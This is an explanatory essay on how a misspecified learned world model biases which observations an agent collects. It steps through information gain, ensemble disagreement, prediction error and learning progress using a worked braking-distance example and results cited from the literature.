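# How errors in an agent's learned world model bias what it observes and lead to unsafe decisions

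## An agent that chooses its own observations

A world model is a learned model that takes an agent's observations so far and an action it might take, and assigns probabilities to what will happen and what the agent will observe next. The agent can be any system that acts on its surroundings and receives observations in return, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a laboratory system that decides which experiment to run. Engineers let such agents learn their models from experience because nobody can write down in full how a road junction or a chemical process behaves. The agent plans by using the model to predict the consequences of possible actions, then takes the action with the best predicted consequences.

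These systems differ considerably in what they predict. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, includes Dreamer, which learns its behaviour from trajectories that its own model generates, DayDreamer, which learned on physical robots, and MuZero, whose model predicts only what its search for good moves requires. It also covers TD-MPC2 for continuous control across many tasks, Genie for visual environments that respond to a user's actions, and OccWorld, which forecasts where objects will be in the space around a car.

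### The observation loop

Much of the statistical theory of wrong models assumes that data come from outside, as a fair sample of the cases the learner cares about. An agent that acts does not receive such a sample, because its model affects which data it collects. It fits the model to its data, uses the model to rank the available actions or observations, carries out the highest-ranked one, adds the result to its data, and fits the model again.

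In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) stress that a learner that chooses its own observations relies on its model both to select data and to draw inferences from them. An error in the model can therefore affect both steps. The paper concerns active learning, in which the learner ranks candidate observations by an acquisition score, an estimate of how useful each would be. An agent that pursues only reward is in much the same position, however, because it sees only the outcomes of the actions it takes.

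Wang and colleagues divide the loop into six stages: data and observations, the agent's internal state, its predictions, its planning, its actions, and the feedback that updates the model. In the feedback stage, the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. This is how it corrects itself, but unrepresentative evidence can also make a failure persist.

### Three ways for a model to be wrong

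Suppose a driver wants to predict how long it takes her to reach the airport. She has made the trip twice, both times on a wet Sunday, and expects the next trip to take as long as those did. She has too little data. If she keeps making the trip at different hours and in different weather, her estimate will become accurate.

Now suppose that she has made hundreds of trips but gives zero probability to the motorway ever being slower than the old road. When it is slower, she blames an accident or a slow lorry. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the data, so a prior of zero stays at zero however many trips she makes. If she had started at one in a million, enough slow trips would have changed her mind.

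A model can also be too simple to represent the truth. Suppose the driver keeps one average time for the trip, but the drive takes 20 minutes in quiet hours and 50 in rush hour. If nine in ten of her trips fall in quiet hours, her average will approach 23 minutes, and a thousand more trips will only bring it closer to 23. No single figure can be right for both periods, and her model doesn't include the time of day.

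A learner's model class is the set of all models it can represent. A model is misspecified when the class does not contain the true environment. Tang and colleagues name typical causes: an omitted variable (here, the hour), a false assumption about the noise, or a class too simple for its subject. They also identify a part of a predictor's error that the training data do not affect, which is the gap between the truth and the best predictor in the class, averaged over the cases where the learner's performance matters.

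More data can therefore fix errors caused by too little data or by a prior that gives the truth a low but nonzero probability, but not errors caused by a prior of zero or a model class that doesn't contain the truth. Even the fixable errors require the right kind of data, which the agent has to collect. The driver who has made only two Sunday trips must at some point drive on a Monday. The driver whose model uses one average for all hours has no reason to try the rush hour, because she expects a trip at eight in the morning to teach her nothing that a Sunday trip wouldn't. She may not discover her error until she has to catch an early flight.

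### Lack of knowledge and chance

A designer might try to guard against this by having the agent track its own uncertainty. The agent then has to distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much the agent learns. For example, someone who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw. To learn, the agent should look where its epistemic uncertainty is high and avoid spending effort on outcomes that are unpredictable only because they are random.

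The two are harder to tell apart than to define. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the widely used methods for separating them are fundamentally incomplete, and illustrate this with an artificial data set. The data on the left side follow a curve that is difficult to learn, with almost no noise, while those on the right follow a simple curve with a lot of noise. They trained an ensemble of separately fitted neural networks and used the spread between the networks' predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. On the left, the networks missed the true curve in similar ways, so their disagreement stayed low, and the estimated noise came out far too high.

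This happens because such a network estimates the noise from the size of its own errors, and nothing in the training separates errors due to chance from errors due to a wrong curve. An agent that trusted these estimates would treat the left side as well explored and inherently unpredictable, when it was neither.

Jiménez and colleagues accept that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, but they point to a bias that remains because of finite data and regularisation, the constraints that keep a network from fitting noise. This bias distorts the uncertainty estimates even when the model class contains the truth. Unlike misspecification in the strict sense, it can shrink with enough data from the affected region, but an agent that avoids the region will not collect those data.

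*A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on wind-power forecasting, splits a misspecified model's total uncertainty into an epistemic part, an aleatoric part and a residual due to the model's limits. It does not estimate the residual, which is difficult to quantify in practice. It concludes that predictions can be unreliable without showing high uncertainty.

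If no model in the class is true, the usual measure of how far each one is from the truth is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average extra surprise at data drawn from the true distribution when a forecaster uses the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something that does happen approaches zero. Given plenty of data, a Bayesian learner with a misspecified model will typically settle on the member of its class with the smallest divergence from the truth.

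When an agent's actions affect which data it receives, they also affect which model fits best, because the average is taken over that data. If nine in ten of the driver's trips are quiet, her best single estimate is 23 minutes. With an even split, it is 35. The estimate differs only because she chose to drive at different times, since the road and her model class are the same in both cases.

### Agents smaller than their world

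Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that misspecification is normal for any agent that is part of the world it acts in, rather than a design fault that better engineering would avoid. Theories of rational action usually place the agent outside its environment, like a player who can hold an entire video game in his head, list every game he might be playing, and rule out those that conflict with what he sees. An agent inside the environment is smaller than the environment, and a complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent. Such an agent cannot store even one fully accurate hypothesis, let alone a list that includes the true one.

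The agent lacks realizability, the condition that its prior gives the true environment at least some probability. Even without realizability, a Bayesian learner's total prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis it considers by at most a fixed amount, the negative logarithm of the probability it first gave that hypothesis. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that the learner's beliefs can still oscillate forever, its probabilities may not match actual frequencies, its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, and it may fail to identify what causes what.

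The guarantee that survives without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among those the agent considers, also covers only prediction. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments and that no computer can run, predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, but the existing proofs that it *acts* well assume realizability. This hardly matters for a learner that only watches. An agent that chooses its observations, however, has no guarantee that it will choose them well, even if it predicts the resulting data accurately.

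Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that a small agent might know the exact laws and starting conditions of its world but be unable to work out what follows from them. This would be a different kind of ignorance, but the agent would still have to plan using approximations.

Making the agent larger does not remove the limit either. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, represent the agent as a small machine that runs inside a universal computer, with the computer as its environment. They prove that such an agent always faces a partly hidden world with infinitely many states, whatever its own capacity. Their proof concerns worlds that can carry out any computation and that contain the agent, so it does not cover a board game with fixed rules, where a learned model can be exactly right. A model can also be incomplete in ways that affect no decision, so misspecification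 alone does not prove danger.

### Whether a capable agent could do without a model

Agents that learn directly which action to take in each situation, without an explicit world model, may still have this problem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any generally capable agent must learn a world model, under the following assumptions.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, the transition probabilities do not change over time, and the agent observes the full state. The agent behaves deterministically and accepts goals made up of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or of alternatives between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

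Under these conditions, anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probabilities that govern the environment. Suppose an experimenter wants to know the probability P that pressing a lever opens a door. The experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can start with one action and then see the door open at most k times in a fixed number of presses, or start with a different action and then see the door open more than k times. A competent agent will choose whichever is more likely. By varying k and finding the value at which the agent's first action switches, the experimenter can estimate P with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

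The bound tightens as the agent fails less often or masters longer goals, but it still allows large relative errors for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an event with a probability of 0.5, and at most about 0.015 for an event with a probability of 0.01. The second bound is larger than the event's probability, so an agent can meet the standard and still treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that the agent may not need to learn some low-probability transitions. They also prove that an agent with only immediate goals need not learn a world model.

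In a small test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with low average error even though their agent failed completely at some goals. They trained the agent on trajectories from a random policy, so the test provides no evidence about agents that select their own data.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to randomising agents with a failure rate below one half, and to partially observed environments. The extension requires goals to be stated in terms of the true states of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations.

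The theorem shows that an agent that succeeds at every goal within a long horizon cannot have a badly wrong model of the common transitions. An agent could still do well at its usual tasks and have a poor model of everything else, roughly like the driver with her one average. The theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. If we assume instead that the agent does well by the standard of its own model, the same procedure returns that model, whether it is right or wrong.

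We should thus expect an agent working in the open world to have an incomplete or mistaken world model. Because the agent uses this model to choose its actions, the model's mistakes also affect what it observes next. Sometimes the agent soon finds evidence against its model, but sometimes the model leads it to observations that seem to confirm the mistake. Some mistakes never affect an important decision. For example, the driver's 23-minute figure does no harm as long as she flies on Sundays. We therefore need to ask when a wrong model keeps the agent from seeing evidence of its errors, and when that causes harm.

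## How a wrong model misjudges which observations are informative

Designers mostly rank the observations an agent could make by one of four acquisition scores: expected information gain, ensemble disagreement, prediction error or learning progress.

| Score | Inputs | High when | Uses the real outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | The model's probabilities for its own parameters and for each outcome | The predicted outcomes would change the agent's beliefs a lot | No |
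| Ensemble disagreement | The predictions of several separately trained models | The predictions differ | No |
| Prediction error | A prediction and what then happened | The prediction was far off | Yes |
| Learning progress | The model's errors before and after more training | The errors are falling | Yes |

All four scores depend on the agent's model, so a wrong model can distort them. Sometimes it produces false certainty, where the score is low even though the model is wrong, and the agent sees nothing worth learning. It can also produce false interest, where the score stays high even though the agent has nothing to learn, because the outcomes are random or no model in its class can fit them.

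### Expected information gain

Suppose an agent could run an experiment x and observe an outcome y. It does not know the right values of its model's parameters, θ, but it has probabilities p(θ) for them. The expected information gain of the experiment is

EIG(x) = Σ p(y | x) × KL( p(θ | x, y) ‖ p(θ) ), summed over all outcomes y.

To compute this, the agent lists the possible outcomes of x and uses Bayes' rule to work out what it would believe after each one. It measures how far each of those beliefs is from its present belief using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, then averages the divergences, weighting each by the outcome's probability p(y | x). *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the dominant criterion for adaptive experiments in many fields, particularly the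 behavioural sciences.

The weights p(y | x) come from the model because the agent hasn't run the experiment yet. The true probabilities of the outcomes are not in the formula. If the model gives an outcome zero probability, that outcome adds nothing to the score, however much the agent would learn from it. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that the agent's assumptions about how θ produces outcomes also determine its updated beliefs, so a wrong model affects the score through both the weights and the updated beliefs. The score may then favour experiments that are highly informative according to the model but much less informative in practice.

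Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated two experimenters with wrong models. One fitted a straight line and assumed Gaussian noise, although large errors were more common than Gaussian noise would produce. The other compared the success rates of two variants and underestimated how much the counts would vary. Over 10,000 runs, measured gains were larger under the standard score than under a more cautious version, but Abdulsamad and colleagues call this comparison "self-referential" because the standard score uses the experimenter's wrong model to measure gains. The experimenters' beliefs were badly overconfident, and the true parameters fell inside the stated ranges far less often than they should have.

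The standard score still helped with the straight line, where experiments with the highest expected information gain led to a typical parameter error of 0.26, against 0.68 for random experiments. For the two variants, it made almost no difference (0.106 against 0.109). Both models were wrong only about the noise, so their parameters still had true values that the data could reveal. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) similarly found that a modified score can match the standard one when the model is right and tends to beat it when the model is wrong.

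### A braking test

The misjudgment can be worse when the model has the wrong functional form. Suppose an agent has to learn a car's stopping distance. The true distance is 0.1v² metres at a speed of v metres per second, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. But the agent assumes that distance is proportional to speed, d = βv, and has to estimate β. It correctly assumes that each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation σ of 1 metre. Its prior variance for β is 1, and it may test at speeds up to 10 m/s.

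Before a test at speed v, the predicted distance is uncertain for two reasons. Not knowing β contributes a variance of v²s², where s² is the current variance of β, and noise contributes σ². For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the expected information gain is

½ ln(1 + v²s²/σ²).

Before the first test, s² and σ² are both 1, so the score is ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats at 10 m/s and ½ ln 26 = 1.63 nats at 5 m/s (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Each test reduces s², which lowers the score at every speed, but the score is always highest at the highest speed, so the agent runs every test at 10 m/s.

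At that speed the car does stop in 10 metres, so the measurements cluster around 10 and the estimate of β approaches 1. Each test adds v²/σ² = 100 to the precision of the estimate, 1/s². After 25 tests the precision has risen from 1 to 2,501, and the estimate is 1.0 ± 0.02. The model then predicts that a car travelling at 20 m/s will stop in 20 ± 0.4 metres. The true distance is 40 metres, so the error is 50 times the stated uncertainty.

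The 25 results scatter by about a metre around 10 metres, as the model predicts, so they don't reveal its error. A few tests at 5 m/s would have revealed it, because the model predicts a stopping distance of 5 metres at that speed and the car stops in 2.5. But the score ranked those tests lower from the start.

Now suppose someone lifts the speed limit. The agent expects to gain only 0.07 nats from a test at 20 m/s, so it may well skip the test if it weighs the test's value against the effort of running it. If it ran the test anyway and measured 40 metres, its beliefs would shift by about 24 nats, over 300 times what it expected. It would still raise β only to 1.14 and predict 23 metres for its next test at 20 m/s, because no straight line through zero fits both sets of results.

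Sloman and colleagues show that with linear models like this one, the choice of tests doesn't depend on the results. The formula contains only the speed, the assumed noise and the variance of β, and each test reduces that variance by an amount that doesn't depend on the measurement. The agent could therefore plan every test in advance, and it would plan the same tests if braking distance really were proportional to speed. With nonlinear models, the results do affect later choices.

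The schedule depends on the model class, so the agent tests for a curve only if its model already allows for one. If the class also included a v² term, the same score would lead the agent, in the long run, to run about half its tests at 5 m/s and half at 10 m/s, and the results would reveal the curve.

An agent can also overestimate an observation's expected information gain, and it will do so wherever it assumes too little noise. If the noise were really 3 metres and the agent still assumed 1 metre, it would expect to gain 2.31 nats from its first test at 10 m/s. With the correct noise level, the expected gain is 1.25 nats.

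### Ensemble disagreement

Expected information gain is difficult to compute exactly for a large neural network, so a common substitute is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five networks to predict what an agent would observe after each action. The networks started from different random weights, and each learned from its own random resample of the agent's data. The agent's reward for an action was the variance of the five predictions. Where the agent had collected plenty of data, the predictions would agree and the reward would fall, so the agent would move on to places where the predictions still differed.

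Pathak and colleagues chose this score partly because it copes with randomness. If a screen shows black (0) or white (1) at random, every network eventually predicts 0.5, and the disagreement disappears even though no network can predict the next picture. The agent can also compute the score before acting, because the score doesn't depend on what happens next. For the same reason, however, the score doesn't measure how well the predictions match reality.

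Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used disagreement to plan further ahead. Their agent, Plan2Explore, looks for actions that should lead to novelty later, whereas earlier curious agents typically measured a situation's novelty only after reaching it. Plan2Explore first fits a world model to the images it has collected and trains five small networks to predict the features of the next image. It then trains an exploration policy on trajectories generated by the world model, with the networks' disagreement as the reward. It follows this policy in the environment to collect more images, then repeats the process.

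Plan2Explore explored simulated bodies without a task, then received tasks such as walking or flipping and learned them inside its model. Across 20 tasks, it almost matched an agent that had received rewards throughout. This is good evidence that disagreement can guide exploration when a network can learn the environment's dynamics, but little evidence about cases where it can't.

Sekar and colleagues derive their score from expected information gain, which equals the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part due to noise. If the noise is modeled as the same everywhere, the score depends only on how much the networks' predictions differ. Sekar and colleagues treat the five networks as a sample of everything the agent considers possible, and they expect the predictions to become identical once the agent has explored the whole environment, but networks can also make identical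 predictions that are wrong.

When an agent plans inside its world model, the model determines which places the agent expects to be able to reach as well as how informative they seem. If the model wrongly predicts that a door is a solid wall, no imagined trajectory goes through it, so the agent never counts the networks' disagreement about the room behind it.

In *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020) describe an agent, LOVE, that uses several models to predict long-term reward. It adds a multiple of the spread in those predictions to their average, so it explores only where its uncertainty could matter to the task. On simulated robot control tasks, its sample efficiency (how much it learned from a given amount of experience) was on average over 20% better than that of the methods they compared it with. They assume that the models' predictions will align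 where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce. Subtracting the spread instead of adding it would make the agent cautious, but it would take the models' agreement as a sign of safety even when they were all wrong.

The braking example breaks this assumption. If the agent trains five straight-line models, each on its own resample of the 25 results, all five predict a braking distance of about 20 metres at 20 m/s. Every test was at 10 m/s, so each model's β is roughly the average distance in its sample divided by 10. These averages differ by about 0.2 metres, so the values of β differ by about 0.02 and the predictions at 20 m/s by about 0.4 metres. If all five models trained on the same 25 results, they would agree exactly.

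The agent has no data from within 10 m/s of 20 m/s, yet the models make nearly the same prediction at that speed because none of them can represent a curve. Their average prediction there is 20 metres too low, which contributes 400 to the squared error, while the variance between models contributes only 0.16. Adding a hundred more straight-line models would not correct this error.

### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

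Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that, for several reasons, neural networks often don't disagree with one another more readily than straight lines do where data is lacking, even though they are much more flexible.

The members of a standard deep ensemble all train on the same data, so their spread shows how the predictions depend on the random start and the order of training, but not how they would change with a different data set. Jiménez and colleagues tested how much this matters, using the artificial curve on which they had shown that networks miss the truth in similar ways. They drew 20 separate data sets and trained 10 networks on each. Compared with the total spread of these networks, the spread of an ordinary ensemble of 10 was too small. Resampling a single data set, as Pathak and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem, and no method based on the networks' spread measures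 an error that they all share. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

Networks in an ensemble can also become too similar during training, a problem that *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) calls "epistemic collapse". The paper studied networks that make predictions about linked points, such as traffic sensors on a road network. The networks started from different random values and ended with different weights, but they computed nearly the same function. They agreed even when test conditions differed from training and their errors grew. Under these conditions, the ensemble improved the probability forecasts by less than 3%, measured by log-likelihood. On one data set, a different kind of model reported much more epistemic uncertainty and made better forecasts, so more uncertainty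 was warranted.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace slow engineering simulations, also warns that ensemble disagreement signals an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond to it differently. This is because the method doesn't explicitly compare new inputs with the training data. Engineers have to check by experiment whether the members' responses differ on unfamiliar inputs.

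*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that when the data don't determine the predictions, disagreement within an ensemble can simply reflect the networks' random starting values. In the paper's worked case, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the exact Bayesian variance, where α is the scale of the starting values and τ is the spread of the prior. Doubling α therefore quadruples the apparent uncertainty without any change in the data. Flexible networks trained only at 10 m/s could disagree about braking at 20 m/s by almost any amount, depending on α. As the paper notes, an ensemble would measure the uncertainty correctly if its members were faithful samples from the right Bayesian posterior, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that they are.

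One might try to avoid these problems by using models built by different groups. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined an ensemble of pretrained models that simulate human answers to questions in several countries, and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the simulators. Disagreement among the simulators still identified unreliable estimates of differences quite well, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.16 lower for estimates of absolute levels, which would be expected if subtracting one estimate from another cancels much of the shared error. Using only one model from each pretraining family left the score for differences almost unchanged, at 0.88.

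Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is often informative, so an agent has good reason to investigate it, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the agent has nothing left to learn. The theory offers limited reassurance here. For example, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) analyses how well ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty under the assumption that some setting of the model's parameters generates the data exactly, which doesn't hold when the agent's model is misspecified.

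### Prediction error and the noisy television

To avoid relying entirely on its model's own estimates, an agent can predict the next observation, act, and use the size of its prediction error as its score. It then learns to seek out situations like those where its errors were large. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this method, the original form of artificial curiosity, in 1991. It can detect a wrong model that information gain and disagreement would miss.

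A large prediction error doesn't mean that the agent can learn to predict better. If a screen shows black (0) or white (1) at random with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore has as much incentive to watch the screen on its thousandth visit as on its first. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

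*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested whether randomness distracts an agent that is rewarded for prediction errors by adding a television to a simulated maze. The agent could change the channel, which brought up a random new picture. The television drastically slowed learning, though with enough time the agents sometimes learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. According to the study, ordinary events can have the same effect if the agent can't predict them because its learning algorithm is poor, its model class is too limited or it sees only part of the environment.

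*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) reports that the option to fire confused a surprise-driven agent even before a television was added. The television consisted of random images covering a quarter of the agent's view, which changed either at every step or only when the agent took a special action, depending on the version. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but where each one will land is so hard to predict that the robot could keep playing with them and ignore everything else.

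One early remedy was to have the agent predict only the features of its observations that it could affect. The agent then ignores a television that changes by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this fails once the agent has a remote control, because the agent's own actions then cause the random changes. Another approach, rewarding the agent for visiting situations it has rarely been in, worked reliably in small grid worlds, but in larger environments almost every situation is new.

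*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that received a bonus for novelty with one that learned to reach a goal. The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with a noisy television, even after it had found the goal. The difference in performance was smaller. The television lowered the novelty-seeking agent's success rate by about 11% and the goal-directed agent's by about 8%. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes reliable exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

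The braking example shows how a wrong model class creates false interest. Suppose the agent uses prediction error as its score and can test at either 5 or 10 m/s. If it has tested only at 10 m/s, its first test at 5 m/s will show an error of about 2.5 metres, and it will return to that speed because the score is high. This interest is justified at first, because the error is evidence that the model is wrong. But as the agent runs more tests at 5 m/s, β falls and the predictions at 10 m/s get worse. The agent will eventually run about two tests at 5 m/s for every one at 10. β will settle near 0.83, leaving a systematic error of about 1.7 metres at both speeds, and the agent will keep switching between them without improving its predictions.

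### Learning progress

A natural response is to reward the agent only while its predictions are improving. The learning-progress score is the amount by which further training reduces the model's error on some observations. A random screen soon scores zero because further training doesn't reduce the error. A task the agent has mastered also scores zero, so the agent spends its time on things it can still learn.

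Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, tested such a score in a virtual room. The agent stood in the middle and could turn to watch one of four moving displays at a time. Some objects moved back and forth or at random, while others chased each other or played peekaboo. With a score based on learning progress, the agent focused more on complex but learnable behaviour, and it learned a better world model than agents driven by ensemble disagreement or a novelty bonus. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that earlier measures of progress were hard to estimate in complex environments, which is why other researchers had turned to disagreement. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* later proposed another version of the score, inspired by evidence that people monitor their learning progress when they explore.

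Learning progress handles noise well, but it can lead an agent to stop testing while its model is still wrong. In the braking example, once β has settled near 0.83, further tests no longer reduce the error at either speed. The score falls to zero and the agent stops testing, even though its predictions are still wrong by 1.7 metres at both speeds. A score of zero can mean that the model is right, that the outcomes are random, or that the model class is too limited to improve. An agent that tracks only its progress cannot tell which is true. If it also tracked the size of its errors, it could rule out the first explanation, but it would need to know how much noise to expect to distinguish the other two.

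### A robot that scores actions by what it would learn

An agent can also use information gain to find out what state it is in, rather than which parameters are right. Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model*, tested this on a wheeled robot with a camera that had to reach the place shown in a goal image. The room was about 4.7 by 6.3 metres, and identical black desk chairs lined three of its walls, so a single view often didn't reveal where the robot was. The robot's world model had learned from 100 minutes of human-controlled driving.

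At each decision, the robot generated eight candidate action sequences and used the model to predict what it would observe during each. It then gave each sequence an epistemic score and a goal score. The epistemic score was the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the robot's estimates of its state before and after the predicted observations. This score has the same form as expected information gain, with the hidden state in place of the parameters θ, and it also depends on observations generated by the model itself. The goal score measured how closely the predicted images resembled the goal. The epistemic score dominated early in each trial, and the goal score gradually became dominant.

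The robot reached its goal in 75% of 36 trials, against 53% for a version that used only the goal score. Even with an imperfect model, looking for information helped a lot when the robot started out facing the ambiguous chairs and had to explore. It succeeded in 78% of those trials, against 28% for the goal-only version. For instance, it would turn around to look for a landmark, while the goal-only version largely stayed where it was. When the robot started with a distinctive view, the goal-only version did slightly better (78% against 72%), a difference of one trial in 18.

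Yokozawa and colleagues also checked whether the epistemic score reflected uncertainty or just a change in the view. They had the model simulate the same half-turn from ambiguous and from distinctive views. The score was only about 6% higher for the ambiguous views (13.3 against 12.5).

Yokozawa and colleagues associate most of the failures with prediction errors near similar-looking or close-up objects, such as the black chairs and several stools. In one test of the model alone, it predicted a black chair by the wall when the real view was a corridor with a red stool. They say such small errors could disrupt the goal score, especially when the robot turned close to objects along the wall. They don't attribute these failures to the epistemic score, although the robot computes it from the same predicted observations. The success rate fell to 37.5% (6 of 16 trials) when they added stools that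 were absent during training and, in some trials, changed the colours of the familiar ones.

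## What self-selected data do to the model

An agent that ranks observations by one of these scores will usually collect a lopsided set of data. In the braking example, it ran all 25 tests at 10 m/s, although it may later have to predict stopping distances at any speed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the inputs in the training data are distributed differently from the inputs the model is used on, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Here, that relation is how the car's stopping distance depends on its speed, which is the same whichever speeds the agent tests.

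Covariate shift can cause active learning bias, the extra error that arises when a model learns from observations it selected instead of representative ones. Sloman and colleagues measure it as

ALB = (expected loss after training on selected data) / (expected loss of the best model in the class) − 1,

where both losses are averages over the cases the learner cares about. A value of 0.5 means that the trained model has half as much loss again as the best model in its class.

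The goal of training is a low average error over all the cases a learner will meet, but the learner can compute the average only over cases it has observed. If it picks those cases because they are unusual or difficult, this average is a biased estimate of the error over all cases, and training minimises the wrong quantity (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021, *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*). Farquhar and colleagues found that only two of 15 much-cited papers on active learning for images mentioned this bias, and neither addressed it.

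### When the model class is right

Skewed data do little lasting harm if the model class contains the truth. Suppose the braking agent assumes that distance is proportional to the square of speed, d = βv², and runs the same 25 tests at 10 m/s. It will estimate β as 0.1 ± 0.002. Because β is the same at every speed, the agent can use this estimate to predict correctly that a car travelling at 20 m/s stops in 40 ± 0.8 metres.

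In 1992, David MacKay dismissed worries about selective sampling on the grounds that Bayes' rule uses the result of an experiment but not the learner's reason for choosing that experiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this argument assumes a well-specified model.

The data must also determine the model's parameters. If the agent assumes d = av + bv², tests at 10 m/s reveal only the sum 10a + 100b, which many combinations of a and b can produce. But an agent that chose tests by expected information gain would also test at 5 m/s, and the results at the two speeds together would determine both parameters.

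Tang and colleagues checked the well-specified case by fitting a quadratic model to data from a quadratic curve. Over 20 runs, several ways of choosing ten inputs to measure gave similar errors, however far those inputs departed from the test distribution.

### Braking tests at one speed and at many

A misspecified model has to be wrong somewhere, and the training data determine where. Suppose the agent assumes d = βv again and will need predictions at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s. Over those speeds, a line with slope β has a mean squared error of

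1.25 + 33.3(β − 0.75)² m².

The best slope is therefore 0.75, and an agent that spreads its tests evenly will approach it. A line with this slope overestimates the stopping distance below 7.5 m/s and underestimates it above. An agent that tests only at 10 m/s will instead approach a slope of 1, which has a mean squared error of 3.33 m², compared with 1.25 m² for the best slope. With squared error as the loss, its active learning bias is 3.33/1.25 − 1 = 1.67.

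The tests at 10 m/s make the worse of the two lines look better. At that speed, the line with slope 0.75 misses by 2.5 metres, a squared error of 6.25 m², which is five times its true average. The line with slope 1 has no systematic error there. More tests at 10 m/s only make the agent more confident in the wrong ranking.

A few tests at other speeds help less than one might expect. If the agent spreads a tenth of its tests evenly from 0 to 10 m/s and runs the rest between 9 and 10 m/s, its slope will settle near 0.94. The table compares the results after many tests, without random noise.

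| Speeds tested | Slope β | Mean squared error, 0–10 m/s | Prediction at 20 m/s (truth: 40 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 10 m/s | 0.75 | 1.25 m² | 15 m |
| One tenth evenly, the rest from 9 to 10 m/s | 0.94 | 2.50 m² | 18.9 m |
| Only 10 m/s | 1.00 | 3.33 m² | 20 m |

The agent with evenly spread tests has the lowest average error up to 10 m/s but the worst prediction at 20 m/s. Its data represent the speeds it expected to need, which did not include 20 m/s. Representative data lower the average error, but the model class remains wrong. Even if the agent spread its tests evenly from 0 to 20 m/s, it would fit a slope of 1.5 and predict 30 metres at 20 m/s, still 10 metres short.

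Evenly spread tests do leave evidence that something is wrong, which an agent could notice by checking its assumption about noise. The results scatter around the fitted line by about 1.5 metres, more than the 1 metre of noise the agent assumed.

### Three parts of the error

Tang and colleagues split the error of a trained model into three parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best model in the class for the test inputs, and f̂ the model that the agent actually learned. The error f̂ − f* is the sum of f̄ − f* and f̂ − f̄. Squaring the sum and averaging over the test inputs gives

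E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The term E[(f̄ − f*)²] is the misspecification bias, which would remain even if the agent found the best model in its class. The term E[(f̂ − f̄)²] is the estimation bias, which grows as the agent's model gets further from that best model. The cross term is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign and amplify each other, and negative when they tend to cancel.

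For the agent that tests only at 10 m/s, the split is 3.33 = 1.25 + 2.08 + 0. The cross term is zero because the learned line differs from the best line by 0.25v, which is proportional to speed, and the best line's errors are uncorrelated with speed. If they were correlated, tilting the line slightly would reduce the average error, so it would not be the best line. The same argument applies to any model that is linear in its parameters, provided the parameters can take any value.

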